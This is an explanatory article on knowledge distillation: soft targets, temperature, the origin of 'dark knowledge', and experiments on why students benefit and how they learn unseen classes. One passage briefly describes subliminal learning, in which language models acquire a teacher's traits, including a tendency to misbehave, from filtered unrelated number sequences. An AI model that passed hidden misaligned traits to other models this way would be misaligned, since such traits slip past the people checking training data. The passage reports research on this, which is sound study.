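# Dark knowledge in knowledge distillation and the transfer of hidden traits

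## Distillation, soft targets and the term "dark knowledge"

Knowledge distillation is a machine-learning method in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually a very large model or an ensemble (several models whose predictions are averaged). Running it for every user would take too much computing power, so engineers train a smaller model to give nearly the same answers. They first used the method for image and speech recognition and later for language models. Google, OpenAI and Amazon now offer it as a service, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* (2025).

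A teacher model that labels a photograph "dog" also gives a small probability to "cat" and a smaller one to "cow". A student model that imitates all of these numbers learns from the small ones too. Dark knowledge is the information in the relative probabilities a teacher gives to answers other than its top one.

### What a classifier outputs

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For each input the network computes one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. With $N$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$, the probability of class $i$ is

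$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by their sum makes them add up to one. The softmax first divides the logits by the temperature $T$, which is normally 1.

Suppose the logits for a photograph are 10 for dog, 4 for cat and 1 for cow. The softmax divides each logit by the temperature, exponentiates the results and scales them to sum to 1. This gives probabilities of about 0.997, 0.002 and 0.0001 at temperature 1, and about 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11 at temperature 5. Raising the temperature preserves the ranking but brings the probabilities closer together, because the ratio of two probabilities is $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$. Cat is 20 times as probable as cow at temperature 1 and 1.8 times as probable at temperature 5. Both sets come from the same logits, and the higher temperature only makes the small probabilities large enough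 to affect training.

Ordinary training gives the model a hard label for each example, a target that marks one answer and gives no information about the others. For the photograph, the hard label is 1 for dog and 0 for the rest. Soft targets, or soft labels, are the teacher's full set of output probabilities, here 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11, used as training targets in place of the hard label or alongside it. With $N$ classes, a hard label can carry at most $\log_2 N$ bits on average, or about 3.3 bits for a choice among ten digits, but soft targets are real numbers and have no such limit.

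The student learns to imitate the teacher on a set of inputs called the transfer set. This set can be the teacher's own training data or unlabeled data, since the teacher supplies the targets. The procedure does not require the transfer set to resemble the teacher's training data.

### The student's loss and its gradient

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from its target. For distillation the common choice, as Gou, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation*, set out in their survey, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities $p$ and the student's probabilities $q$:

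$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the teacher's distribution $p$ and the student's distribution $q$ is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which made distillation popular, used the cross-entropy $C = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$ instead. The two losses differ by a term that depends only on the teacher, so they train the student identically. The teacher and student use the same raised temperature during training, and the finished student runs at temperature 1.

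The gradient of this loss shows what the student learns from each class. Write $v_i$ for the teacher's logits and $z_i$ for the student's. Putting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy, and using the fact that the $p_i$ add up to one, gives

$$C = -\sum_i p_i \frac{z_i}{T} + \log \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$$

Differentiating with respect to one student logit then gives

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}(q_i - p_i)$$

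Training moves each of the student's logits in proportion to the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities for that class. At temperature 1, this gap is tiny for any class that both models give a tiny probability, even if the student's logit is far from the teacher's.

At a temperature that is high compared with the logits, the exponents are small and $e^x \approx 1 + x$. Adding a constant to all the logits of an input leaves the softmax unchanged, so one can assume that both sets of logits average zero. Both denominators then reduce to $N$, so the student's probability $q_i$ is about $(1 + z_i/T)/N$ and the teacher's $p_i$ is about $(1 + v_i/T)/N$. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by $T$ gives the gradient:

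$$\frac{q_i - p_i}{T} \approx \frac{z_i - v_i}{N T^2}$$

Apart from the constant, this is the gradient of $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (z_i - v_i)^2$, so distillation in the high-temperature limit amounts to matching the teacher's logits by squared error. A class with a probability of one in a billion counts as much in the loss as any other.

A student that matches the teacher's dog logit but swaps the other two illustrates the size of the effect. Its logits are 10, 1 and 4, while the teacher's are 10, 4 and 1. The last column below shows how strongly the loss pushes the student's cat logit up toward the teacher's value, multiplied by $T^2$ to make the rows comparable.

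| Temperature | Teacher's probabilities (dog, cat, cow) | Upward push on the cat logit, times $T^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997, 0.002, 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.68, 0.21, 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.42, 0.31, 0.27 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.97 |
| Limit | equal | 1 |

Here, a hard label would push the cat logit slightly in the wrong direction, down, because it treats every class except dog as equally wrong.

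When the true labels are available, Hinton and colleagues add a second loss, the cross-entropy with the hard label at temperature 1. They found that this loss usually works best with a considerably lower weight than the soft-target loss. Because the gradient of the soft-target loss shrinks as $1/T^2$, they multiply that loss by $T^2$, which keeps the balance between the two roughly constant when the temperature changes.

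Raising the temperature does not always help, because the teacher's training barely constrains its very negative logits, which may be partly noise. A moderate temperature lets the student ignore them. In experiments on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues found that all temperatures above 8 gave similar results when the student had at least 300 units in each of its two hidden layers. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked significantly better than higher or lower ones. They took this to suggest that a student too small to absorb everything the teacher has learned does better without the most negative logits.

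### Where the method and the phrase came from

The idea is older than the term "distillation". Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), in *Model Compression*, compressed large ensembles into smaller, faster models, usually without a significant loss in performance. They ran unlabeled data through the ensemble and trained a compact model on its scores.

Ba and Caruana (2014), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, used the same method to test whether networks with many layers compute anything that a shallow one could not. On TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded speech, a network with one hidden layer of 8,000 units got 23.1% of speech sounds wrong when trained on the original labels. A shallow network of about the same size got 21.6% wrong when trained on the averaged logits of nine deeper networks, slightly better than a three-layer network of similar size trained on the labels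 (21.9%). Both shallow networks trained on the same 1.1 million inputs, but the second did not use the labels. A shallow network of this size could therefore represent the better function, but training on hard labels had not found it.

Ba and Caruana trained on the logits directly, using squared error, and reported that this beat every loss on probabilities they tried. One reason they gave was that logits of 10, 20 and 30 produce the same probabilities as logits of −10, 0 and 10, although the teacher's internal state differs between the two cases. Squared error on raw logits passes this difference on to the student, which no softmax loss can do at any temperature. Whether this helps seems to depend on the task. In *Knowledge Transfer Pre-training*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2015) got better results from softened probabilities than from logit matching in their speech experiments.

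The phrase "dark knowledge" goes back at least to 2 October 2014, when Geoffrey Hinton gave a lecture called *Dark Knowledge* at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. In the abstract, Hinton (2014) imagined an ensemble that gives a picture of a BMW a one-in-a-billion probability of being a garbage truck, which is negligible but still far greater than its probability of being a carrot. He called this knowledge "practically invisible in the class probabilities" and argued that it defines a measure of similarity between classes, which makes a good classifier much easier to learn. He also made the stronger claim that most of an ensemble's knowledge lies in the relative probabilities of these extremely improbable wrong answers.

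Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's slides, *Dark knowledge*, tie the phrase to temperature, because softening the outputs reveals the dark knowledge. According to Quanta Magazine, Hinton was alluding to dark matter, which astronomers infer from its gravity because it gives off no light. *Deep Learning, Dark Knowledge, and Dark Matter*, a paper by Sadowski, Collado and colleagues from a 2014 workshop on particle physics, soon used the phrase for what passes from deep networks to shallow ones. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's 2015 paper, now usually cited for dark knowledge, keeps the example of the BMW, the garbage truck and the carrot but does not contain the phrase. A conference had rejected the paper, and it came out as a workshop paper and preprint.

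### The first result on handwritten digits

The first experiment in the 2015 paper used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units. It was trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each step so that the network cannot rely on any one of them, and with random shifts of the images by up to two pixels. It made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network with two hidden layers of 800 units, trained without dropout or shifted images, made 146. Hinton and colleagues then trained the same small network again, still without dropout or shifted images, but also trained it to match the teacher's soft targets at temperature 20. It made 74 errors.

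| Network | Training | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 1,200 units | Hard labels, dropout, shifted images | 67 |
| Two layers of 800 units | Hard labels only | 146 |
| Two layers of 800 units | Hard labels and the large network's soft targets | 74 |

Soft targets thus removed 72 of the 79 extra errors that the small network made compared with the large one. The paper reports single counts, with no spread over repeated runs. Chance can shift a count of about 70 by roughly eight, so the student is hard to distinguish from its teacher, but the drop from 146 is far too large to be chance. The cause of the drop is less certain. The baseline run had no regularization to keep the small network from fitting accidents of the training data, and any target less extreme than 1 and 0 could provide some. The comparison cannot separate this effect from knowledge of which digits look alike. Regularization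 alone is a weaker explanation for a further run, in which the student recognized most 3s although its transfer set had none.

Hinton and colleagues also tested distillation on a speech model with 85 million parameters, a slightly outdated version of the one behind Android's voice search. They trained ten copies from different random starting values. A single copy classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly, and the ten together classified 61.1% correctly. One model of the original size, distilled from the ten, reached 60.8%.

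### From classes to tokens

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary often has a hundred thousand or more. At each position in a text, the model computes a logit for every token, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. A passage of a thousand tokens is therefore about a thousand classification problems, and every formula above applies to each of them. By 2019 developers had distilled BERT, a language model that Google used in its search engine, into the smaller DistilBERT.

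In language modeling, the dark knowledge in the probabilities below the top one covers other acceptable answers as well as mistakes of varying severity. A digit has one right label, but after "she poured herself a cup of" both "tea" and "coffee" are good continuations, and "gravel" is a bad one.

Language models can be distilled in two ways, which differ in how much dark knowledge the student receives. In logit distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary or the top few tokens, which requires access to those probabilities. In sampled-token distillation, the student trains only on text the teacher wrote, which anyone who can prompt the teacher can collect. Each token in that text acts as a hard label. Because the teacher samples each token from its probabilities, a large body of text still reflects them statistically, though any one sentence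 looks like ordinary writing.

This is the setting of subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. A trait here is a behavioral disposition, such as a preference, a habit or a tendency to misbehave. In experiments published in 2025, language models picked up such traits from number sequences generated by their teachers, even after the sequences were filtered, provided that student and teacher had started from the same or closely matched parameter values. The finding led researchers to return to older work on what information a teacher's outputs carry.

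## What the probabilities of wrong answers tell the student

The student's drop from 146 errors to 74 on handwritten digits could come from learning which digits look alike, or from training on softer targets of any kind. Researchers have since proposed other explanations and built unusual teachers to distinguish between them: some with scrambled outputs, some stopped after one pass through the data, and one that is only a formula.

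### Similarity between classes, or confidence in the example

According to Hinton and colleagues, the probabilities of wrong answers help the student because they show which other classes an image resembles. For one handwritten 2, the teacher may rate "3" a thousand times as probable as "7", and for another 2 the reverse, though all these probabilities are tiny. The hard label is "2" for both images. A student that matches the probabilities learns which 2s look like 3s, and so learns something about 3s from a picture of a 2.

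In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained students with exactly the same architecture (arrangement of layers and connections) as their teachers, so compression played no part. Each student started from new random values and trained on its teacher's outputs. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, the students made fewer errors than their teachers.

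The gradient suggests that distillation might work simply by giving less weight to ambiguous or mislabeled photographs, an explanation that doesn't depend on similarity between classes. For the correct class, the gradient is $q_* - p_*$, where $q_*$ is the student's probability for that class and $p_*$ is the teacher's. With a hard label, it would be $q_* - 1$. The two are nearly equal when the teacher is confident, but when the teacher is unsure, the soft target pushes the student less strongly toward the correct class.

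Furlanello and colleagues tested each idea. In the confidence-weighting test, they trained students on hard labels only and weighted each photograph in proportion to the teacher's highest probability for it. In the shuffling test, they trained students on the teacher's probabilities after randomly reassigning all but the highest one. A photograph that the teacher scored 0.68 dog, 0.21 cat and 0.11 cow might become 0.68 dog, 0.11 cat and 0.21 cow. Shuffling preserves how unsure the teacher is about each photograph, but not which classes it confuses.

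| Network size (parameters) | Teacher's error | Student, full outputs | Student, shuffled outputs | Student, confidence weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.84% | 17.84% |
| 16.1 million | 17.69% | 16.69% | 17.43% | 17.42% |
| 22.4 million | 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.84% | 17.16% |
| 50.4 million | 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.34% | 17.12% |

On average across the four networks, full outputs lowered the error by 0.99 percentage points, shuffled outputs by 0.38 and confidence weights by 0.11. Reweighting the examples therefore explains little of the gain. About two-fifths of the gain remained after shuffling, and the rest depended on each wrong class keeping its own probability.

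These shares are rough. Furlanello and colleagues also trained a second student from each teacher, with a different random start. For the smallest network, the second student's error was 17.61% instead of 16.95%, a difference as large as the effects being measured. The errors in the other three pairs differed by at most 0.13 points.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing regularizes a classifier without any teacher. It takes a fraction $\alpha$ of the probability from the hard label and spreads it evenly over all $N$ classes, so that the target for class $k$ becomes

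$$y'_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{N}$$

With label smoothing over ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the right class gets a probability of 0.91 and every other class gets 0.01. These targets discourage extreme confidence but contain no information about the image beyond its label.

Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, showed how close the two methods are. Write $H(y,q)$ for the cross-entropy with the true label and $u$ for the uniform distribution, which gives every class $1/N$. Up to a constant, the losses are

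$$\text{smoothing:}\quad (1-\alpha)\,H(y,q) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, q)$$

$$\text{distillation:}\quad (1-\alpha)\,H(y,q) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

with both the teacher's $p$ and the student's $q$ softened by the temperature in the last term. Distillation is label smoothing with a learned distribution in place of the uniform one, and label smoothing is distillation from a teacher that guesses at random. If soft targets only regularize, the choice between $p$ and $u$ should hardly matter.

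Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that label smoothing can make a teacher more accurate but its student less accurate. They repeated the digit experiment with two teachers. One trained on hard labels with dropout and had a test error of 0.67%, and its student reached 0.74%. The other trained with label smoothing and had a lower error of 0.59%, but its student reached only 0.91%. On 10,000 test images, the students made 74 and 91 errors, a gap that chance could produce. A larger experiment on CIFAR-10 supports the finding. Smoothing improved the teacher for smoothing strengths $\alpha$ up to 0.6, but students of smoothed teachers did no better than the same small network trained directly on smoothed labels, and sometimes did worse. Students of hard-label teachers beat that network at every temperature tried.

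Müller and colleagues attribute this to how smoothing changes the teacher's internal representations. Smoothing sets the same target for every wrong class, so training pulls all images of a class into a tight cluster at equal distances from the other classes. A network trained on hard labels keeps broad clusters, and its outputs show how much a particular poodle resembles a tench, a kind of fish. Smoothing erases almost all of this information. They also estimated how much the difference between two logits reveals about which training image produced it. Late in a smoothed teacher's training, the estimate fell to little more than one bit, just enough to distinguish between two classes.

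Others dispute the practical conclusion. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reports that students of smoothed teachers reach similar or better validation accuracy, and concludes that the more accurate teacher distills better however it was trained. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) attributes the conflict to temperature, reporting that with a smoothed teacher, high temperatures shift the student's internal representation of an image toward similar classes and make distillation ineffective. This fits the digit experiment, in which Müller and colleagues matched logits by squared error, which is the high-temperature limit of distillation. They trained their CIFAR-10 students of smoothed teachers at temperature 1, and the teachers added nothing beyond what smoothed labels provided.

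### Weak teachers and a teacher made by formula

Müller and colleagues degraded the similarity information but kept the teacher accurate. Yuan and colleagues instead tested an inaccurate teacher, a ResNet18 (a mid-sized image network) trained for a single pass through CIFAR-100. It classified 15.48% of test images correctly, and they used it to teach two small networks, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2. They also designed a teacher by hand that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and divides the remainder equally among the other 99, and softened its probabilities at a high temperature. In both cases, the students also trained on the true labels.

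| Source of the soft targets | MobileNetV2 accuracy | ShuffleNetV2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, hard labels only | 68.38% | 70.34% |
| Ordinary label smoothing | 69.32% | 70.83% |
| ResNet18, fully trained (75.87% accurate) | 71.05% | 72.05% |
| ResNet18 after one pass (15.48% accurate) | 70.65% | 71.82% |
| Hand-written formula | 70.88% | 72.09% |

The barely trained teacher produced about 85% of the benefit of the fully trained one. This is weaker evidence against the similarity account than it looks, because the teacher's 15% accuracy was fifteen times what guessing would give among 100 classes, so it had already learned some coarse resemblances between classes. The formula is stronger evidence against that account because it contains no such resemblances, yet it matched the real teacher. Small networks also improved larger ones. With MobileNetV2 as its teacher, ResNet18's accuracy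 rose from 75.87% to 77.28%.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that regularization is at least as important as similarity. Their result conflicts with the shuffling test, in which most of the gain depended on assigning the probabilities correctly. One reason may be that a single ResNet18 trained on the same photographs as its student has little to pass on, so a good regularizer can equal it. A comparison with an ensemble might have come out differently. Ordinary label smoothing recovered only about a third of the benefit for either network, so the form of the regularizer also matters.

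Weak teachers had already helped in speech recognition. In *Recurrent Neural Network Training with Dark Knowledge Transfer*, Tang, Wang and Zhang (2015) trained a recurrent network, which processes sound step by step and is hard to train on little data. Trained on hard labels alone, it got 13.57% of words wrong, compared with 11.40% for a simpler network. When they trained it first on the simpler network's soft targets and then on the hard labels, its error fell to 10.57%, below its teacher's. It fitted the training data less closely than before but did better on new recordings, as expected if the soft targets acted as a regularizer.

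Modern language models can also learn from teachers no stronger than themselves. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using each of 24 teachers that differed in size and amount of training. A teacher that differed from the student only in its random seed raised average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 1.5% relative to ordinary training. A smaller, less trained teacher, with 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens of training, raised it by 1.3%. The strongest teacher, with 8 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, raised it by 2.8%, less than the 4.3% from a teacher of the student's own size trained on 300 billion tokens. Lu and Liu picked the best of six weightings of the teacher's loss for each pair and each type of evaluation, which inflates all these figures and may explain part of the gains near 1%.

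A stronger teacher can be less useful to its student, and one possible reason is that its wrong-class probabilities show the resemblances between classes more faintly. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024) compares small and large image networks as teachers on the same photographs. The large ones spread their wrong-class probabilities more evenly, though the same few classes stood out in both. The comparison shows one photograph per dataset, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

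### Labels with less noise

Some inputs have no single right answer. Suppose that 70% of a set of similar blurred photographs show a dog and 30% show a cat, and that the dataset has one label for each. If the student assigns probability $q$ to "dog", the gradient on its dog logit is $q - 1$ when the label is "dog" and $q$ when the label is "cat". The average over many such photographs is $q - 0.7$, but neither label gives that value on its own. A soft target of 0.7 for "dog" gives it every time.

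In *Why Distillation Helps* (2020), Menon, Rawat and colleagues gave a statistical account of why a teacher's probabilities help the student. The ideal targets would be the true class probabilities for each input, because training on them has the same expected loss as training on sampled labels, but with lower variance. These probabilities are unknown, so the teacher estimates them. Using the estimates reduces variance but can introduce bias, so the best teacher is the one whose estimates are closest to the true probabilities. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a review, points out that this need not be the teacher with the highest classification accuracy. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) adds that the argument does not explain why a lower-variance loss should make the student more accurate.

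Label smoothing can make a teacher's confidence in its top answer better match how often that answer is right. On CIFAR-100, Müller and colleagues used it to reduce the calibration error, the usual measure of this mismatch, from 0.150 to 0.024. But well-calibrated confidence in the top answer evidently does not guarantee good estimates for the other classes, and the statistical account depends on both.

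Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, worked out how much the lower variance is worth. Their main model is a generalized linear model, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. The teacher uses all the input variables and the student only some of them. Let $s$ be the student's prediction for an input $x$, $t$ the teacher's and $y$ the label. If the teacher has learned the true average of $y$ for each input, then

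$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - s)^2 \mid x\big] = \mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) + (t - s)^2$$

When the student is near its best solution, the left side controls the noise in training steps on real labels. Training on the teacher's labels removes $\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)$ and leaves only $(t-s)^2$, so distillation helps most where labels vary most for a given input, and does nothing where the input determines the label. Xie and colleagues also proved that both kinds of training reach the same solution, even on a finite dataset, so in this model distillation saves steps without improving the final student. In their other model, which approximates a matrix by a much simpler one, both again reach the same solution, and distillation gets there faster when the teacher has already discarded many small components that the student would otherwise have to suppress.

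The effect can be tested on text, where "tea" and "coffee" can both follow the same words. Xie and colleagues divided web text into parts by how uncertain a language model was about each next token, using this uncertainty as a stand-in for label variance. They trained a small GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on each part, with and without a larger GPT-2 as teacher. With the teacher, the small model reached the same loss in fewer steps on every part, and the reduction was largest on the most uncertain text.

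Lu and Liu cite Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who found that with enough data, a student of the best-chosen teacher does no better than the same model trained directly. Lu and Liu measured their gains at a fixed budget of 50 billion tokens, so faster early learning could account for some of them.

### Features that a single network misses

Label noise cannot fully explain why distillation helps on photographs, because networks still gain from it on CIFAR, whose labels are nearly free of noise. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) propose a "multi-view" theory for this case in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*.

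Suppose most pictures of cars show both wheels and headlights, and a few show only one of them. A network that happens to learn wheels first will soon classify most cars correctly. Its loss is then close to zero, and too few hard pictures remain to teach it about headlights. It memorizes those pictures instead, and it fails on new ones where only the headlights are visible. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) summarizes this theory and gives the memorized share as about a tenth of the training data. Another network, with different random starting weights, learns headlights first. An average of several such networks covers both features.

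The student learns the missing feature from soft targets. If a cat's eyes in a picture look a little like headlights, the ensemble may rate the picture 90% cat and 10% car, and the student can match the 10% only by detecting headlights. On this account, dark knowledge is information about which features a picture contains.

For artificial data with this structure and a two-layer network, Allen-Zhu and Li proved how the errors compare. If a single network has an error of about $0.5\mu$, where $\mu$ depends on the data, then both an ensemble and a student trained to match it have at most $0.01\mu$. A student of one identical network has at most $0.26\mu$, because it combines the features its own random start favors with those of its teacher. The proof covers a constructed case. Their accuracies on CIFAR-100 show how far real networks follow it:

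| Architecture | Single network | Ensemble of ten | Student of the ensemble | Student of one identical network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 73.74% | 73.14% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 79.03% | 78.12% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 84.69% | 83.81% | 83.56% |

Across six architectures, the student kept between 40% and 84% of the ensemble's advantage. Distilling from a single teacher of the same architecture improved the student by 1.5 to 2.2 points, and using an ensemble of ten added only 0.2 to 0.9 more. The theory also predicts that averaging several students of an ensemble should help little, because each has already learned most of the features. The results fit this prediction better. For ResNet-34, averaging ten ordinary networks added 5.2 points, while averaging ten students added 2.0.

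Allen-Zhu and Li also tested models that only learn weights for a fixed set of features. Ensembles of these models were more accurate than single models, but distillation did not transfer the gain to the student. In one CIFAR-10 case, the single model scored 69.15%, the ensemble 73.29% and the student 68.82%. This reconciles their results with those of Xie and colleagues, whose linear models also have fixed features. A teacher cannot change where such a student ends up, because the student cannot learn new features.

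### How closely students match their teachers

All the accounts based on information assume that the student comes to resemble the teacher. Fidelity is how closely the student matches the teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured it as the share of inputs for which teacher and student give the same top answer, and as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between their probabilities. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a perfect copy repeats the teacher's mistakes.

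On an easy task, a student can closely match its teacher. Researchers trained a small network on only 200 handwritten digits, which left it about 85% accurate, and then trained an identical network on its outputs for a large set of images. With enough images, the two networks agreed on over 99% of test digits.

On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-20 student did not fully match its ResNet-20 teacher, although it could have done so by learning the teacher's exact parameter values. After 300 passes through the data, the student agreed with the teacher on 78.95% of its training images. After 5,000 passes, at least ten times the usual number, it agreed on 83.3%. The training procedure failed to find a match that the student was capable of.

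To test how close to the teacher's solution a student must start, Stanton and colleagues started students at points between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students that started a quarter of the way or less settled into a different and worse solution, while one that started three-eighths of the way reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. Starting from the teacher's initial weights didn't help. Agreement on test images was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from an unrelated random start. Subliminal learning, by contrast, does depend on a shared initialization.

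A student that matches its teacher more closely is not always more accurate. A perfect copy would have exactly its teacher's accuracy, so a student that beats a teacher with the same architecture must have copied it imperfectly. When Stanton and colleagues added artificially generated images to the transfer set, students agreed more with a single ResNet-56 teacher, but their test accuracy fell toward the teacher's. With an ensemble of three as the teacher, agreement and accuracy both rose slightly. In another experiment, with an ensemble of five, the highest agreement on test images was 86%, and students of a completely different teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as much because both were usually right. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a similar result for language models. Distillation made students resemble their teachers more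 than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the degree of resemblance had no statistically significant correlation with performance.

### Information about the teacher, or easier training

The clearest evidence that soft targets carry information comes from a speech experiment by Hinton and colleagues. The teacher, a single speech model with 58.9% accuracy, had trained on about 700 million examples. A new network of the same size, trained on the hard labels of 3% of those examples, reached 44.5% before its accuracy began to drop. With the teacher's soft targets for the same 3%, it reached 57.0% and stayed there, recovering 12.5 of the 14.4 points lost by training on less data. Hinton and colleagues did not run label smoothing as a control. It would probably have improved accuracy somewhat, but a rule for softening labels contains no information about the other 97% of the recordings.

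When teacher and student have trained on the same data, the student gains a few points at most, and much of that gain comes from easier training. Part of it comes from targets that restrain the student's confidence and are steady instead of noisy. On small networks, the hand-written formula gave nearly all of the gain without any knowledge of the images. The shuffling test gives a lower estimate of the share of the gain that needs no teacher, and even shuffled outputs still show which photographs were difficult for the teacher.

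Beyond their regularizing effect, the probabilities of wrong answers carry information specific to the class and the image, and smoothing the labels used to train the teacher damages that information. It often adds less than a percentage point of accuracy. Only this information could teach a student to recognize a digit missing from its transfer set, though, since a regularizer treats every absent class alike.

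## Learning classes and facts absent from the student's data

### A digit the student never saw

Hinton and colleagues repeated their handwritten-digit experiment after removing every 3 from the transfer set. The student trained on the teacher's soft targets for about 54,000 images of the other nine digits. It made 206 errors on the 10,000 test images, compared with 74 for the student that had seen all ten digits. Of the 206 errors, 133 were on the test set's 1,010 threes, so the student recognized 87% of the threes without having seen one in training.

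Most of the errors on threes occurred because the student's bias for class 3 was much too low. A bias is a constant that the network adds to a class's logit for every input. Hinton and colleagues raised the bias for class 3 by 3.5, which multiplies the odds of "3" against any other digit by $e^{3.5}$, or about 33. The student then made 109 errors, only 14 of them on threes, so it classified 98.6% of the threes correctly. Errors on the other nine digits rose from 73 to 95.

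In a more extreme version, the transfer set contained only 7s and 8s, and the student got 47.3% of the test images wrong. Lowering the biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6, which divides their odds against the other digits by about 2,000, reduced the error to 13.2%. Because 7s and 8s make up about a fifth of the test set, the corrected student must have recognized more than four in five images of the eight digits missing from its transfer set.

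| Digits in the transfer set | Bias correction | Test errors | Errors on 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | None | 74 | Not reported |
| All except 3 | None | 206 | 133 of 1,010 |
| All except 3 | Class 3 raised by 3.5 | 109 | 14 of 1,010 |
| Only 7 and 8 | None | 4,730 | Not reported |
| Only 7 and 8 | Classes 7 and 8 lowered by 7.6 | 1,320 | Not reported |

Hinton and colleagues chose the corrections that gave the fewest errors on the test set, so the corrected figures are slightly optimistic. But the correction only fixed the student's tendency to answer "3" too rarely. Adding the same constant to a logit for every image cannot teach a network what a 3 looks like, so the student must have learned the shape from the soft targets for other digits.

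### Why images of other digits are enough

The student never saw a 3, but every target included a probability for class 3, which gave it a small amount of explicit information about the missing class. Even if the teacher rates an image a million times more likely to be a 2 than a 3, the ratio at temperature 20 is only $10^{6/20}$, or about 2.

A small linear example shows how such numbers can define a class. Suppose the teacher computes its class-3 logit from two features of the image, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with weights 2 and −1:

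$$v_3 = 2x_1 - x_2$$

The student uses the same two features as the teacher but doesn't know the teacher's weights, and it learns by matching the teacher's logits. Its transfer set has two images, neither of them a 3. The first has features (1, 0), and the teacher gives it a class-3 logit of 2. The second has features (0, 1), and the teacher gives it a class-3 logit of −1. Only the weights 2 and −1 fit both. The student therefore gives a real 3 with features (3, 1) a class-3 logit of $2 \cdot 3 - 1 = 5$, the same as the teacher's, although no training image had a class-3 logit above 2.

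Hard labels for the same two images would show only that neither is a 3. Training on them would lower the class-3 logit on both images, make both weights negative and give the real 3 a very low score.

Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved a general version of this for linear classifiers with two classes. If the inputs have $d$ features and the student starts with all its weights at zero, it recovers the teacher's weights exactly once it has trained on $d$ examples. With fewer, it learns the part of the teacher's weights that lies in the directions its examples cover. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends the result to a student that starts from any weights $w_0$. If $w_*$ are the teacher's weights and $P_X$ is the projection onto the directions covered by the data, the student ends at

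$$\hat{w} = w_0 + P_X(w_* - w_0)$$

The student keeps its initial weights in directions the data do not cover. In the small example, a student that started at zero and saw only the image (0, 1) would learn the weights 0 and −1, and would give the real 3 a score of −1 instead of 5.

This explanation makes the simplifying assumption that the student and teacher use the same features. A real student learns its own features from pixels, and they may not match the teacher's. Digits are a favorable case because they share strokes. The curves of a 3 also occur in 2s, 5s and 8s, so a student that predicts how much each of those images resembles a 3 must learn to detect those curves.

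The low bias probably comes from imperfect matching. A student that fits the class-3 logits only roughly can still get their average right, and that average is low because none of the images is a 3. Real 3s have much higher class-3 logits, so a student that understates the variation in these logits will score real 3s too low.

### Photographs are harder than digits

On photographs, distillation from an ordinary teacher teaches a student almost nothing about missing classes. *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2020) reports a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in which the transfer set always had about 10,000 images but varied in its number of classes. Students were tested on all ten classes, so a student that knew nothing about the missing ones could score at most 20% with two classes in the transfer set, 40% with four,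 60% with six and 80% with eight. The students scored 19.6%, 34.5%, 46.1% and 58.9%, and 71.2% with all ten classes. These overall scores could hide a few correct answers on missing classes, but they show no sign of anything like the result on digits.

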